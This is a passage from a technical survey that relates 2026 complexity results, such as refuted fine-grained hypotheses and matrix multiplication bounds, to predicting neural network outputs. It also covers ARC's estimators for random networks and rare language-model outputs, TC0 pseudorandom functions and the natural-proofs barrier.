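Researchers refuted other assumptions about polynomial running times in the same weeks. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypotheses about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that sum to zero, and about all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). Anthropic's model Claude found the algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended. In November, Fischer's *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* refuted a hypothesis about finding k points in a hypergraph such that every group of h of them is linked, for h of at least 3.

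| Problem | Conjectured least time | Time of a known algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3SUM on n integers | n² | n^1.9992 |
| Shortest paths between all pairs of n points | n³ | n^2.9995 |
| k mutually linked points among n | nᵏ | n^((1−ε)k), for some ε > 0 that depends on h |
| Orthogonal vectors of length c·log n | n² for large c | n^(2−1/O(log c)), so the conjecture is open |

The savings in the table for 3SUM and APSP are tiny at any practical size. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2 percent below n², before counting constant factors. But the factor saved grows with n, so it meets the definition of a material saving used here. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also give randomised algorithms with expected times of n^1.998 and n^2.998, and according to Chukhin other researchers soon found faster algorithms for 3SUM. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and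 ETH, Oh My!* (2026), suggests retreating to the conjecture that 3SUM needs at least about n^1.5 steps, until an AI system refutes that too.

These results matter for tensor attention, in which each token scores pairs of other tokens, so 100,000 tokens produce 10¹⁵ scores. *Training Tensor Attention Efficiently* (2024) applies the low-rank idea to tensor attention. When thin matrices approximate the n-by-n² table of attention weights well enough, the calculations needed for training take almost linear time instead of cubic time.

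One argument against such speed for all inputs used 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that sum to zero. A layer's score for a triple of tokens is a sum of products of three numbers, one from each token. The expression −(x + y + z)² expands into six such products, so a layer of width 6 can give a score of 0 to triples that sum to zero and a very negative score to all others. A fast algorithm for such layers would therefore solve 3SUM quickly. Under the 3SUM hypothesis, this meant that the layers needed about n² steps, but that bound no longer has a basis.

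The simple method solves 3SUM in n² steps, so 3SUM can't give a cubic bound. Orthogonal vectors with three lists can. This problem asks for three vectors, one from each list, that never all have a 1 in the same position, and the triple score directly counts the positions where they do. The conjecture that this takes about n³ steps is part of a family that Chukhin describes as open. The APSP hypothesis fits less closely, because its inputs contain about n² independent numbers, one for every pair of points, which is more than n tokens of small width can hold.

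The algorithm of Alman and Vassilevska Williams multiplies an N-by-D matrix by a D-by-N matrix, as an ordinary attention head does with its queries and keys, but computes only selected entries. If at most N²/√D entries are selected, it takes about N²/D^0.063 operations, less than one per entry of the full product. This result requires N to be at least D¹⁸, which is about 10³⁸ tokens at width 128.

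### The exponent 9/4

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method whose number of operations grows like n^(9/4), or n^2.25. Shpilka (2026) soon gave an outside account of it in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The matching lower bound followed on 24 November. According to Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), every arithmetic circuit that multiplies two n-by-n matrices has at least (n^2.25)/2 gates that multiply or divide. This bound does not depend on any hardness assumption.

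For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes 69 billion multiplications, while n^2.25 is 134 million and the proved minimum is 67 million. The upper bound multiplies n^2.25 by a constant factor, so it does not guarantee that any program gets near 134 million at this size. The lower bound covers only circuits that add, subtract, multiply and divide numbers as indivisible objects. Gasarch notes that there is no such bound for circuits that work on the bits.

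When one token passes through a layer, a weight matrix multiplies a single vector. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, and each is used in one multiplication. Fast matrix multiplication saves work by combining calculations that use the same entry many times, so it doesn't help here. The exponent matters when a predictor processes many tokens together. The vectors of 4,096 tokens form a second large matrix, and if the constant factor were 1, the work per token would fall from 16.8 million multiplications to about 33,000.

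Attention uses matrices that are large but thin. The table of scores for 100,000 tokens has 10 billion entries, so any method that writes it out takes at least that many steps, whatever the exponent for multiplying square matrices. The algorithm for small scores can take fewer steps because it never writes out the table.

### One token and a fixed matrix

A predictor for a single token has a different advantage because the weights are available in advance and can be preprocessed. How much preprocessing helps depends on the weight matrix.

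Some matrices can be applied to a vector with far fewer multiplications than they have entries. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of rank 64 is the product of a 4,096-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-4,096 matrix, and multiplying a vector by these in turn takes 524,288 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. Even a matrix with full rank and no zero entries can be easy to apply. The Fourier transform multiplies a vector of length N by such a matrix. Aaronson reports a second OpenAI proof from November that this takes N(log N)^(1/2+o(1)) gates that add and scale numbers, with matching upper and lower bounds.

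Even if the matrix has no known structure, the predictor can save work by preparing tables when the vector contains only 0s and 1s. It divides the 4,096 columns into 512 blocks of eight and computes in advance the sum of every possible selection of columns within each block. Each block has 256 selections, so the tables take 32 times as much space as the matrix. For each new vector, the predictor looks up one sum per block and adds them together, which takes about 2.1 million additions instead of up to 16.8 million. Blocks of sixteen reduce the additions sixteenfold, but the tables are then 4,096 times as large as the matrix. If the table size must stay polynomial in n, the number of additions falls by a factor that grows like log n.

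This saving disappears when the vector's entries have many bits, because the method has to run once for every bit position. With 8-bit entries and blocks of eight, it takes as many additions as the ordinary product takes multiplications.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams also build a data structure for thin products. After less than N² steps of preparation, it returns any single entry in about D^0.437 operations instead of D, again only if N is at least D¹⁸. They use it to refute versions of three conjectures about multiplying matrices by vectors that arrive one at a time, in which the algorithm gets hints about what is coming. Because their result is for thin matrices, it does not give a fast way to multiply a large square weight matrix by an arbitrary vector. A counting argument in the next section limits how much computation any preparation can save for most possible weight matrices.

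### Work that is proved necessary

Without any hardness assumption, the best proven lower bounds on the work needed to compute a pass are far below the work standard methods do. The simplest bound is that an exact predictor must read every part of the input that can change the output, which for majority means every bit.

At the start of November 2026, Chukhin wrote that no one had yet proved a superlinear lower bound on the size of general circuits for any function in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The first such bound came from the element distinctness result in Section 2 of OpenAI's preprint *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*. Go Check Yourself formalised the result for circuits with two-input gates. The input is a list of 2ʷ words with 2w bits each, N bits in total, and any circuit that decides whether all the words differ has size at least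 proportional to N(log N)^η for some η > 0. The proof gives no value for η.

Attention is well suited to this problem because it can check, for each position, whether another position holds the same word. Two-input circuits of linear size therefore can't exactly predict a pass that solves the problem at every length. But the bound is only slightly more than linear. A circuit that sorts the words and compares neighbours has size about N log N, so η is at most 1. The bound also doesn't show that an ordinary program needs more than linear time, because the standard conversion of a program into a circuit can add a factor of log N.

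Near-quadratic lower bounds are known for weaker predictors. Chukhin proves that AND, OR and NOT circuits of any fixed depth need at least n^(2−ε) gates to solve the orthogonal vectors problem, for every ε > 0, when the vectors' length is a large enough power of log n. For vectors only slightly longer than log₂n, depth-three circuits need on the order of n² wires. A predictor of this form would therefore need nearly as much computation as comparing all the pairs. The proofs don't cover threshold gates, which a transformer uses, or deeper circuits, which a predictor could use.

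No theorem therefore shows that a pass with quadratic attention needs anything close to quadratic work, and for some heads it clearly doesn't. For example, a head might compare each of 100,000 tokens with all the earlier ones to check whether the same token has occurred before. A predictor can instead keep a table with one entry per vocabulary token and mark each token as it occurs. It gets every answer right with 100,000 lookups, while the head performs more than a trillion operations.

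## A network that stores arbitrary data, and a network with random weights

Proving that a network's function is in TC0 bounds its circuit size only by some polynomial in the input length, which may be n² for one network and n²⁰ for another. Translating a pass into a circuit doesn't compress it, so membership in a small class doesn't by itself provide a way to predict the pass with less computation than running it. For example, a network that stores a table of arbitrary bits needs a larger circuit as the table grows, even though the network's depth stays the same.

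### Storing a billion bits in one hidden layer

Let the input be a 30-bit address, with each bit written as +1 or −1. The hidden layer has one neuron for each of the 2³⁰ (about a billion) addresses. Each neuron's weights are the bits of its own address, so its weighted sum is 30 when the input matches and at most 28 when it doesn't. Subtracting 29 and applying ReLU leaves 1 at the matching neuron and 0 at all the others. The weight from each neuron to the output is the bit stored at that address. One pass takes more than 60 billion operations to output one stored bit.

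A counting argument gives a minimum size for any circuit that does the same job. Describing a gate with two inputs takes 4 bits to choose one of the 16 possible functions of two bits, and about 2 log₂s bits to identify where its two wires come from, if the circuit has s gates. The whole description has s(2 log₂s + 4) bits, so there are at most about 2 to that power such circuits. There are 2ᴺ ways to set N stored bits, and each gives a different function, because two tables that differ at some address give different outputs there. Circuits with s gates can therefore cover all the tables only if

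s(2 log₂s + 4) ≥ N, which means that s is at least roughly N/(2 log₂N).

For N of one billion, the minimum is about 20 million gates. Nearly every table needs at least that many, because circuits whose descriptions are 10 bits shorter than N cover fewer than one table in a thousand. This estimate counts the same circuit more than once, because its gates can be numbered in different orders. Correcting for this raises the minimum to about 33 million.

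This bound needs no hardness assumption, and it holds however much computation goes into finding the circuit. But it doesn't identify any particular hard table. For functions that someone can specify, the best proven bounds are the barely superlinear ones from the previous section.

The same count shows that some functions in a shallow class need much larger circuits than others. Suppose the input has n bits, and the first 3 log₂n of them are an address into a table of n³ bits. A constant-depth circuit with about n³ gates can look up the addressed bit, so this function is in AC0. Most such tables need at least about n³/(6 log₂n) two-input gates, which is more than n² once n is above about 30. With n = 1,000, this is the billion-bit table described earlier. Longer addresses give functions in AC0 that need more than n³ gates, more than n⁴, and so on. This is called a size hierarchy, and it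 means that no single polynomial bounds the size of the predictors required for AC0, the smallest class discussed here.

### Description length and time per question

A computer with random access to its memory can store the same billion bits and answer each question in about 30 steps, one per address bit. That is far fewer than 20 million gates, and about two billion times fewer than the network's 60 billion operations. This doesn't contradict the bound, because every gate of a circuit computes something on every input, whereas the computer reads only a tiny part of its memory to answer a question. The lookup table would still need at least 20 million gates if it were written as a circuit.

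The counting argument also applies to the computer, but it limits only the combined length of the program and its stored data, because fewer than N bits can't distinguish 2ᴺ tables. It doesn't limit the time the computer takes to answer each question.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a similar limit for transformers that repeat their layers as often as needed and store each weight with a fixed number of bits. If the shortest program for a function has K bits, the smallest weight norm (roughly the number of nonzero weights) of a network that computes it approaches K/log₂K as K grows. Each nonzero weight carries about log₂K bits through its position in the network and only a few through its value. A typical billion-bit table therefore needs about 33 million nonzero weights. The theorem doesn't limit how many times the network repeats its layers, so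 it too concerns description length, not running time.

AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without a training set, has a much shorter description than the stored table, but predicting its output from that description takes much longer. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that a short program containing the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determines everything about the network. Predicting a move from that program requires repeating the whole training run first, though longer programs might reach the same result in less time.

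The count limits how much preparation can save for the weight matrices of the previous section. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of 0s and 1s has 16.8 million free bits, and each such matrix defines a different function of the input vector. Most of these matrices need a circuit with close to 400,000 gates, so preparation saves at most a factor of about 40 over one operation per entry. For n-by-n matrices, this factor grows only like log n. The limit doesn't cover a predictor that looks things up in large tables, because such a predictor isn't a circuit.

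Finding the exact average output of the stored table requires reading all billion bits, since changing any one of them changes the average. An estimate from 10,000 random entries is within 0.01 of the average about 95 percent of the time. If we know the bits came from fair coin flips, we can say without any lookups that the average is almost certainly within 0.00005 of one half. Knowing how the weights were generated lets us predict much more about networks with random weights.

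### Averages over the choice of weights

A multilayer perceptron is a network made only of feed-forward layers. The one considered here has n neurons in each layer, and every weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The network is run on each of two input vectors of equal length, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

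Each neuron in the first layer adds up many random terms. For the two inputs, its sums behave like a pair of Gaussian numbers with correlation ρ. ReLU sets half of these sums to zero on average, and the 2 in the variance makes up for that, so in a wide network the vectors keep roughly the same length from layer to layer. Only the cosine changes. Averaging the product of the two ReLU outputs over the Gaussian pair gives its new value:

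ρ′ = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / π

Two inputs at right angles have a cosine of 1/π, or 0.32, after one hidden layer. Applying the formula repeatedly gives 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68 after two, three and four layers. Each application takes a handful of operations, no matter how many neurons each layer has.

The recursion describes an average over all the networks that could be drawn. For any fixed input, the average output over the weights is zero, because reversing the signs of the last layer's weights reverses the output. A particular network's average output over its inputs usually isn't zero, and the recursion gives the typical size of that average. Two random inputs with many entries are nearly at right angles, so with four hidden layers the square of the average output is, in a typical network, about 68 percent of the average squared output. Predicting the network's average output for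 every input would therefore remove about two thirds of the squared error of always predicting zero. But the recursion can't give that average itself, or even its sign, because it doesn't use the network's actual weights.

### The average of one given network

For a network with one hidden layer, an exact formula gives the average output from the weights. Suppose the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 then has a Gaussian weighted sum with standard deviation √(9 + 16) = 5. ReLU replaces negative sums with 0, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or 1.99. A neuron with weights 5 and −12 has standard deviation 13 and average output 5.19. If the network's output is twice the first neuron minus the second, its average is (10 − 13)/√(2π), or about −1.20. In a network with many neurons, this calculation takes about as much work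 as one forward pass. Averaging 10,000 passes would take thousands of times as much work and still leave an error of about 1 percent of the output's standard deviation.

Deeper layers are harder because ReLU outputs are neither Gaussian nor independent. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) handles this with an algorithm that tracks cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the means and covariances. The third and higher cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input and computes each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, up to some order K, without ever running the network on an input.

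Width helps in the covariance step because it makes different neurons less correlated. If two neurons have mean zero, standard deviation 1 and correlation r before ReLU, their covariance afterwards is r/4 + r²/(4π) plus smaller terms. In a wide random network, r is only about 1/√n for two different neurons, so a few terms are enough. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, so cutting the series short for its variance leaves an error that persists at any width. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the variances separately, along with similar quantities at higher orders. When they left out this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the network got wider. With both, the mean squared error falls like 1/nᴷ.

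They prove that for any fixed number of layers, the best version reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in about n/ε² operations, while sampling takes about n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, and the speed-up applies when ε² is at most of order 1/n². Ignoring constant factors, for a width n of 1,000 and ε of 1/1,000, the best version takes a billion operations and sampling takes a trillion. The saving grows with the width, so it is material in the sense used here.

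In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the saving depended strongly on depth. The best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the best versions that tracked cumulants up to order 4 did worse than sampling. These factors compare numbers of arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center, the group behind the paper, notes in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that its unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling does.

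Nothing comparable is available for the exact outputs of the same networks. A network of this width with four hidden layers has 327,680 weights, and apart from reordering and rescaling neurons, different weights give different functions. By the counting bound, a circuit that is exactly right on every input needs about as many gates as there are bits in the weights, up to a logarithmic factor. The estimator needs far less computation than the samples it replaces because many different networks have nearly the same average, and it doesn't have to distinguish their individual outputs.

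### Matching sampling in general

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to detect dangerous behaviour in AI systems before it happens, hopes to extend such methods to trained networks. ARC's *Competing with sampling* states the conjecture behind this work, the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, every type of network should have an estimator that is at least as accurate as sampling in the same amount of time, provided the estimator is given an explanation of the network's structure that is not much longer than the list of weights. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, it may not assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. If a hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs are checked and all give the output 1, a sampling method estimates an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator whose initial estimate was 0, and which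 has no structural reason to revise it for the other inputs, counts only those hundred and estimates 100/2ⁿ.

An explanation could satisfy a naive version of the principle just by stating the average, so ARC requires a single explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

Such an explanation, when it exists, can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a failure occurs only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability with a few million samples and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the failure directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. If the conditions were not independent and tended to occur together, the product would be far too low.

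The Alignment Research Center's results so far are mostly for random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, at estimating how many assignments satisfy a random formula with three variables per clause. Deciding whether formulas of this form are satisfiable is NP-complete, so estimating an average can be easier than deciding the corresponding property. For permanents, which are related to determinants, the methods still do worse than sampling.

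*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* reports that the Alignment Research Center's estimators break down as networks get deeper, even when the weights are random, and offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better ones. The final task, set out in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, uses networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. Contestants had a budget of 2⁴¹ operations per network, equivalent to about 65,000 forward passes, and could use sampling. Entries closed on 17 October 2026.

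The estimators start from Gaussian approximations and add the largest corrections that random weights produce, but training can make particular high-order correlations important. ARC proposes to record this structure as it develops during training, though it has no working method yet. In *returning to arc*, the organisation's executive director writes that anyone can run GPT-5.6 on randomly generated maths problems to measure how often it succeeds, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. The director puts the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent.

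### Rare outputs

Sampling is weakest at estimating very small probabilities. After 65,536 passes, an output with a probability of one in a billion has almost certainly not occurred, and neither has one with a probability of one in a trillion, so sampling is very unlikely to distinguish them.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for this problem on trained transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew input tokens independently from eight distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, and asked how often a given token would get the highest score. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion passes for each model and distribution. They selected tokens, usually 256, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each method about 65,536 passes.

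Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose the output occurs only when three positions all hold a token with probability 1 in 1,000, so the output's probability is 10⁻⁹. If the sampler places that token in each position half the time, the output occurs in one draw out of eight. Each occurrence is given a weight of (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 × 10⁻⁹, so the average is still 10⁻⁹. One method chooses which tokens to favour position by position. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination.

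The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary runs. The simpler one fits a Gaussian curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the vector just before the final scores into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Every first part can then be paired with every second part, so 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion combinations. Sorting makes it possible to count the combinations in which the target token scores highest without trying them all.

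The table gives the average loss of each method, where lower is better. The baseline is the best single guess for all tokens.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, position by position | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
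| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The estimates are still rough. A method would get a loss of 1.48 if it always guessed about four times too low, or about eleven times too high. The decomposition stopped improving with more runs before it caught up with importance sampling, which suggests that its independence assumption is faulty. Wu and Hilton also adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities, partly because the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero.

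In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have those known probabilities in practice. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and an estimator that approaches the rare output in stages. A probability of 10⁻⁹, for example, is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. At each stage, the estimator keeps the internal vectors that come closest to producing the target token, copies them and moves the copies at random within a distribution fitted to ordinary vectors. When over- and underestimates count about equally, the estimator beats the decomposition on the one- and four-layer models and nearly ties with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates count much more heavily, the decomposition can win because it tends to overestimate, a bias that someone checking for catastrophic failures might prefer.

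Wu and colleagues estimated small probabilities for random networks without running the networks. In networks with four hidden layers, they replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a neuron's value exceeds 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 passes, they kept the error below 30 percent for probabilities around one in 570,000, where sampling does worse than guessing zero.

Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which can be much harder than estimating how often that output occurs. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible. But if we treat the hashes as random, we can estimate the probability of each one as about 2⁻²⁵⁶ without running the model, though this doesn't help predict the hash of any particular input.

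## A pseudorandom function computed by a threshold circuit

Nobody can learn to predict a billion random bits from examples, because each bit is independent of the others, and a network that stores them needs a weight for each one. The outputs of a pseudorandom function look just as patternless to anyone without its key, but a key of a few thousand bytes determines all of them. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some pseudorandom functions are in TC0.

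Pseudorandomness is defined by a game in which an observer queries one of two functions, chosen with equal probability, without being told which. The first is a keyed function whose key is drawn at random. The observer may know everything about its design except the key. The second is a truly random function, which gives an independent random output for each new input and the same output whenever an input is repeated. The observer chooses inputs, sees the outputs, chooses more inputs, and then guesses which function produced them. The keyed function is pseudorandom if no observer running in polynomial time can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

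### The Naor–Reingold function

Forbes, Shpilka and Volk (2017), in *Succinct Hitting Sets and Barriers to Proving Algebraic Circuits Lower Bounds*, cite a 1997 construction by Moni Naor and Omer Reingold as a candidate in TC0. Its key is a list of secret numbers a₀, a₁, …, aₙ. For an input of n bits, the output is

g raised to the power a₀ · (the product of those aᵢ whose input bit is 1), modulo a prime p.

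The base g is public. Its order q is the smallest positive integer for which g^q ≡ 1 (mod p), so a power of g modulo p depends only on the exponent's remainder modulo q.

Take p = 23 and g = 2, which has order 11, and let the key be 3; 5, 7, 2. For the input 101, the exponent is 3 × 5 × 2 = 30, or 8 modulo 11. Since 2⁸ = 256 leaves the remainder 3 when divided by 23, the output is 3. The full function is:

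| Input | Exponent modulo 11 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 3 | 8 |
| 001 | 6 | 18 |
| 010 | 10 | 12 |
| 011 | 9 | 6 |
| 100 | 4 | 16 |
| 101 | 8 | 3 |
| 110 | 6 | 18 |
| 111 | 1 | 2 |

The exponents follow a simple pattern: switching on the first bit always multiplies the exponent by 5. An observer who could recover the exponents 3, 4 and 6 from the outputs for 000, 100 and 001 would predict the exponent 4 × 6 / 3 = 8 for 101. Recovering an exponent from a power is the discrete logarithm problem. It takes at most eleven tries modulo 23, but no published method solves it in practical time on ordinary computers when p has 2,048 bits and q has 256.

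The security proof relies on a somewhat stronger assumption, decisional Diffie–Hellman, under which an observer who sees g, gᵃ and gᵇ cannot efficiently tell gᵃᵇ from a random power of g. The proof is easier to follow with the inputs arranged in a binary tree whose root has the value g to the power a₀. At level i, a node with value h has two children, with value h for the bit 0 and h to the power aᵢ for the bit 1. The values at the leaves are the function's outputs.

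If we replace all the values for the bit 1 at the first level of the tree with fresh random powers, then by the assumption an efficient observer can't detect the change. The same is true at each later level. After n replacements, the outputs are all independent and random. An efficient observer who could tell this final tree from the original could also tell two neighbouring stages apart, which contradicts the assumption.

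### Long products in constant depth

The function consists mostly of two long products. The first multiplies the key numbers together, with a 1 in place of each number whose input bit is 0. The second computes the power of g. The circuit has g, g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on built in, so it only has to multiply the ones that make up the exponent. For the input 110, the exponent is 6 = 4 + 2, and 2⁴ × 2² = 64, which is 18 modulo 23. The argument needs these built-in powers because no known TC0 circuit family can raise an arbitrary base to an arbitrary long exponent modulo an arbitrary number.

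To multiply many numbers in constant depth, a threshold circuit works with their remainders modulo small primes, where it can multiply nonzero remainders by adding exponents. For example, every nonzero remainder modulo 7 is a power of 3. To multiply 3, 5 and 2, the circuit treats them as 3¹, 3⁵ and 3² modulo 7 and adds the exponents to get 8. The product therefore has the same remainder as 3⁸, which is 2. The same method modulo 13 gives the remainder 4. The product is 30, the only number from 0 to 90 with both remainders. The circuit finds the exponents in lookup tables, which are feasible because the primes are small, and adds them with threshold gates. Constant-depth threshold circuits can also recover the product from its remainders and divide it by q or p.

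Padded transformers can compute every function in TC0, so one with enough blank tokens can compute this pseudorandom function at any given input length. The key can be in the weights or at the start of the input.

In 2012, Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen proposed other candidates based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. These functions also multiply secret elements selected by the input bits, but then round the result, keeping only its leading digits. Their security depends on a different assumption, that learning with errors (LWE) is hard. LWE is the problem of recovering a secret from many linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong. If the equations were exact, school algebra would find the secret. The elements in the TC0 version are polynomials, which can be multiplied in any order. Other versions multiply matrices, where order matters as it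 does in A5, so the argument above does not put those versions in TC0.

Miles and Viola, also in 2012, proposed much smaller candidates modelled on practical ciphers. For any ε > 0, threshold circuits of constant depth and size n^(1+ε) can compute one of them. With ε = 0.1 and a constant factor of 1, the circuit would have about 2,000 gates for 1,000 input bits. They proved that this candidate's outputs on any three inputs are almost independent, but did not derive its security from a standard problem.

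### Prediction from examples

Suppose a predictor studies some examples of such a function and then gives a chosen output bit correctly for 51 percent of new inputs. An observer could use it to win the game. The observer trains the predictor on the contents of the box and tests it on 100,000 new inputs. For the keyed function it will be right about 51,000 times, and for a truly random function about 50,000 times. If the observer guesses "keyed" whenever the score is above 50,500, the guess will be wrong less than once in a thousand games. So if the function is pseudorandom, no efficient predictor of this kind exists. (Naor and Reingold add a hashing step that turns their outputs into random-looking bits.)

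If TC0 contains pseudorandom functions, then no efficient algorithm can learn every function in TC0 from examples, even if it chooses the examples itself. Low serial depth alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a network's outputs can be efficiently predicted from its past behaviour, even approximately and on typical inputs.

A similar argument rules out many simple surrogates, meaning simpler functions that agree with the original noticeably more often than chance. For example, there are about 87 million rules to check that use at most three of 128 input bits (341,376 ways to choose three bits, times 256 rules for each choice). A computer can check every rule against a million examples. If one of them agreed with the function 51 percent of the time, this check would find it. A truly random function almost certainly agrees with none of them that often, so the observer would again win the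 game.

This argument works only for classes of surrogates that someone can test efficiently. It can't rule out a good surrogate among all small threshold circuits, because one of those circuits computes the function exactly. The function's security only makes that circuit hard to find from examples.

Some predictions remain easy. The average of an output bit must be so close to one half that no efficient sampler can detect the difference, so a predictor can estimate it as one half without running the function. Certain properties of the outputs are also easy to predict. For example, every output of the toy function is a power of 2 modulo 23, so the output 5 never occurs.

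### Prediction from the weights

The security argument doesn't apply to someone who has the network's weights, because they have the key and can run the function. It also doesn't rule out a faster way to compute the function with the key, and a faster way exists for the Naor–Reingold function.

For a 128-bit input and the sizes above (a 256-bit q and a 2,048-bit p), the key has 129 numbers and takes up about 4 kilobytes. Multiplying the selected numbers one after another takes at most 128 multiplications, and combining the stored powers of g takes at most 255 more.

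Larger tables reduce the number of multiplications further. If the predictor stores the product for every pattern of eight input bits, and the power of g for every pattern of eight exponent bits, it needs 16 multiplications to compute the exponent and 31 to compute the output from it. These tables take up a little over 2 megabytes.

The constant-depth circuit does far more work. The second product alone can have 256 factors of 2,048 bits each. To compute it, the circuit needs remainders modulo about 31,000 small primes, which takes about eight million lookups. A padded transformer that uses one token per gate would run all its layers on millions of tokens to get a result that takes 47 multiplications with the tables. As with the permutations in A5, multiplying with the tables takes more sequential steps but much less total work.

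This assumes that the predictor knows where the key is in the weights. If someone arranged the weights to make the key hard to extract, the predictor might have to run the whole pass. But that difficulty would have to come from how the key is hidden, because the function's pseudorandomness only protects against observers who don't have the key.

### The natural-proofs barrier

Pseudorandom functions also help to explain why nobody has separated TC0 from larger classes such as NC1. In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that most proofs that some function lies outside a circuit class contain a test for hard functions. Loff, Sherif and colleagues (2026), in *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove*, list three conditions for such a "natural" proof:

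- The test rejects every function in the class and accepts the function that the proof is about.
- It accepts a noticeable share of all possible functions.
- It runs efficiently when given the function's full table of outputs.

The proof that parity is not in AC0 is an example. Fixing most of the input bits at random very probably makes a function in AC0 simple, but it doesn't do this to parity or to most random functions.

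Suppose the class contains pseudorandom functions. The test must reject them because they are in the class, but it accepts a noticeable share of random functions. It therefore distinguishes the two, which no efficient test should be able to do. So if TC0 contains sufficiently secure pseudorandom functions, no natural proof can show that any function lies outside TC0.

"Sufficiently secure" is a stronger requirement here than in the game. The test may take time polynomial in 2ⁿ, the number of entries in the full table (about a million for 20-bit inputs). The function must withstand observers with that much time, which requires a longer key. For example, if breaking a λ-bit key takes time exp(λ^(1/3)), breaking a key of n⁶ bits takes time exp(n²), which grows faster than any polynomial in 2ⁿ. Loff and colleagues point out that some candidates with very low depth are designed only for observers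 who see polynomially many outputs, so they don't support the barrier.

Loff and colleagues also prove an unconditional version of the barrier for tests that are AC0 circuits. They construct functions that constant-depth circuits can compute but that no such test can distinguish from random ones. Proofs that use such tests therefore can't show that a function needs depth-20 circuits larger than 2 to the power n^(7/15). The best proven bound at that depth, for parity, has an exponent of order n^(1/19).

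The barrier applies to a method of proof, and some proofs avoid it. One that Forbes and colleagues mention is Ryan Williams's proof that NEXP, a class of problems that take exponential time, is not contained in ACC0, a class of constant-depth circuits with remainder-counting gates. Their 2017 paper gave the first evidence of a similar barrier for algebraic circuits, but by November 2026 there were proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the central conjecture about those circuits.

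### The assumptions in December 2026

The security of these functions has to depend on an unproved assumption. If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could find a key that fits the observed outputs, so a proof that pseudorandom functions exist would also prove P ≠ NP.

The refutation of ETH provides no such algorithm, because the new methods for satisfiability don't run in polynomial time. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

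Researchers quickly applied the new methods to cryptographic problems, with theoretical rather than practical results. *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* (Rousseau, 2026) gives a factoring algorithm that uses no randomness and, for every fixed δ > 0, takes fewer than N^δ steps once N is large enough. The previous record for deterministic algorithms was about N^(1/5) steps. Attackers already had randomised methods, such as the number field sieve, that they expect to be faster.

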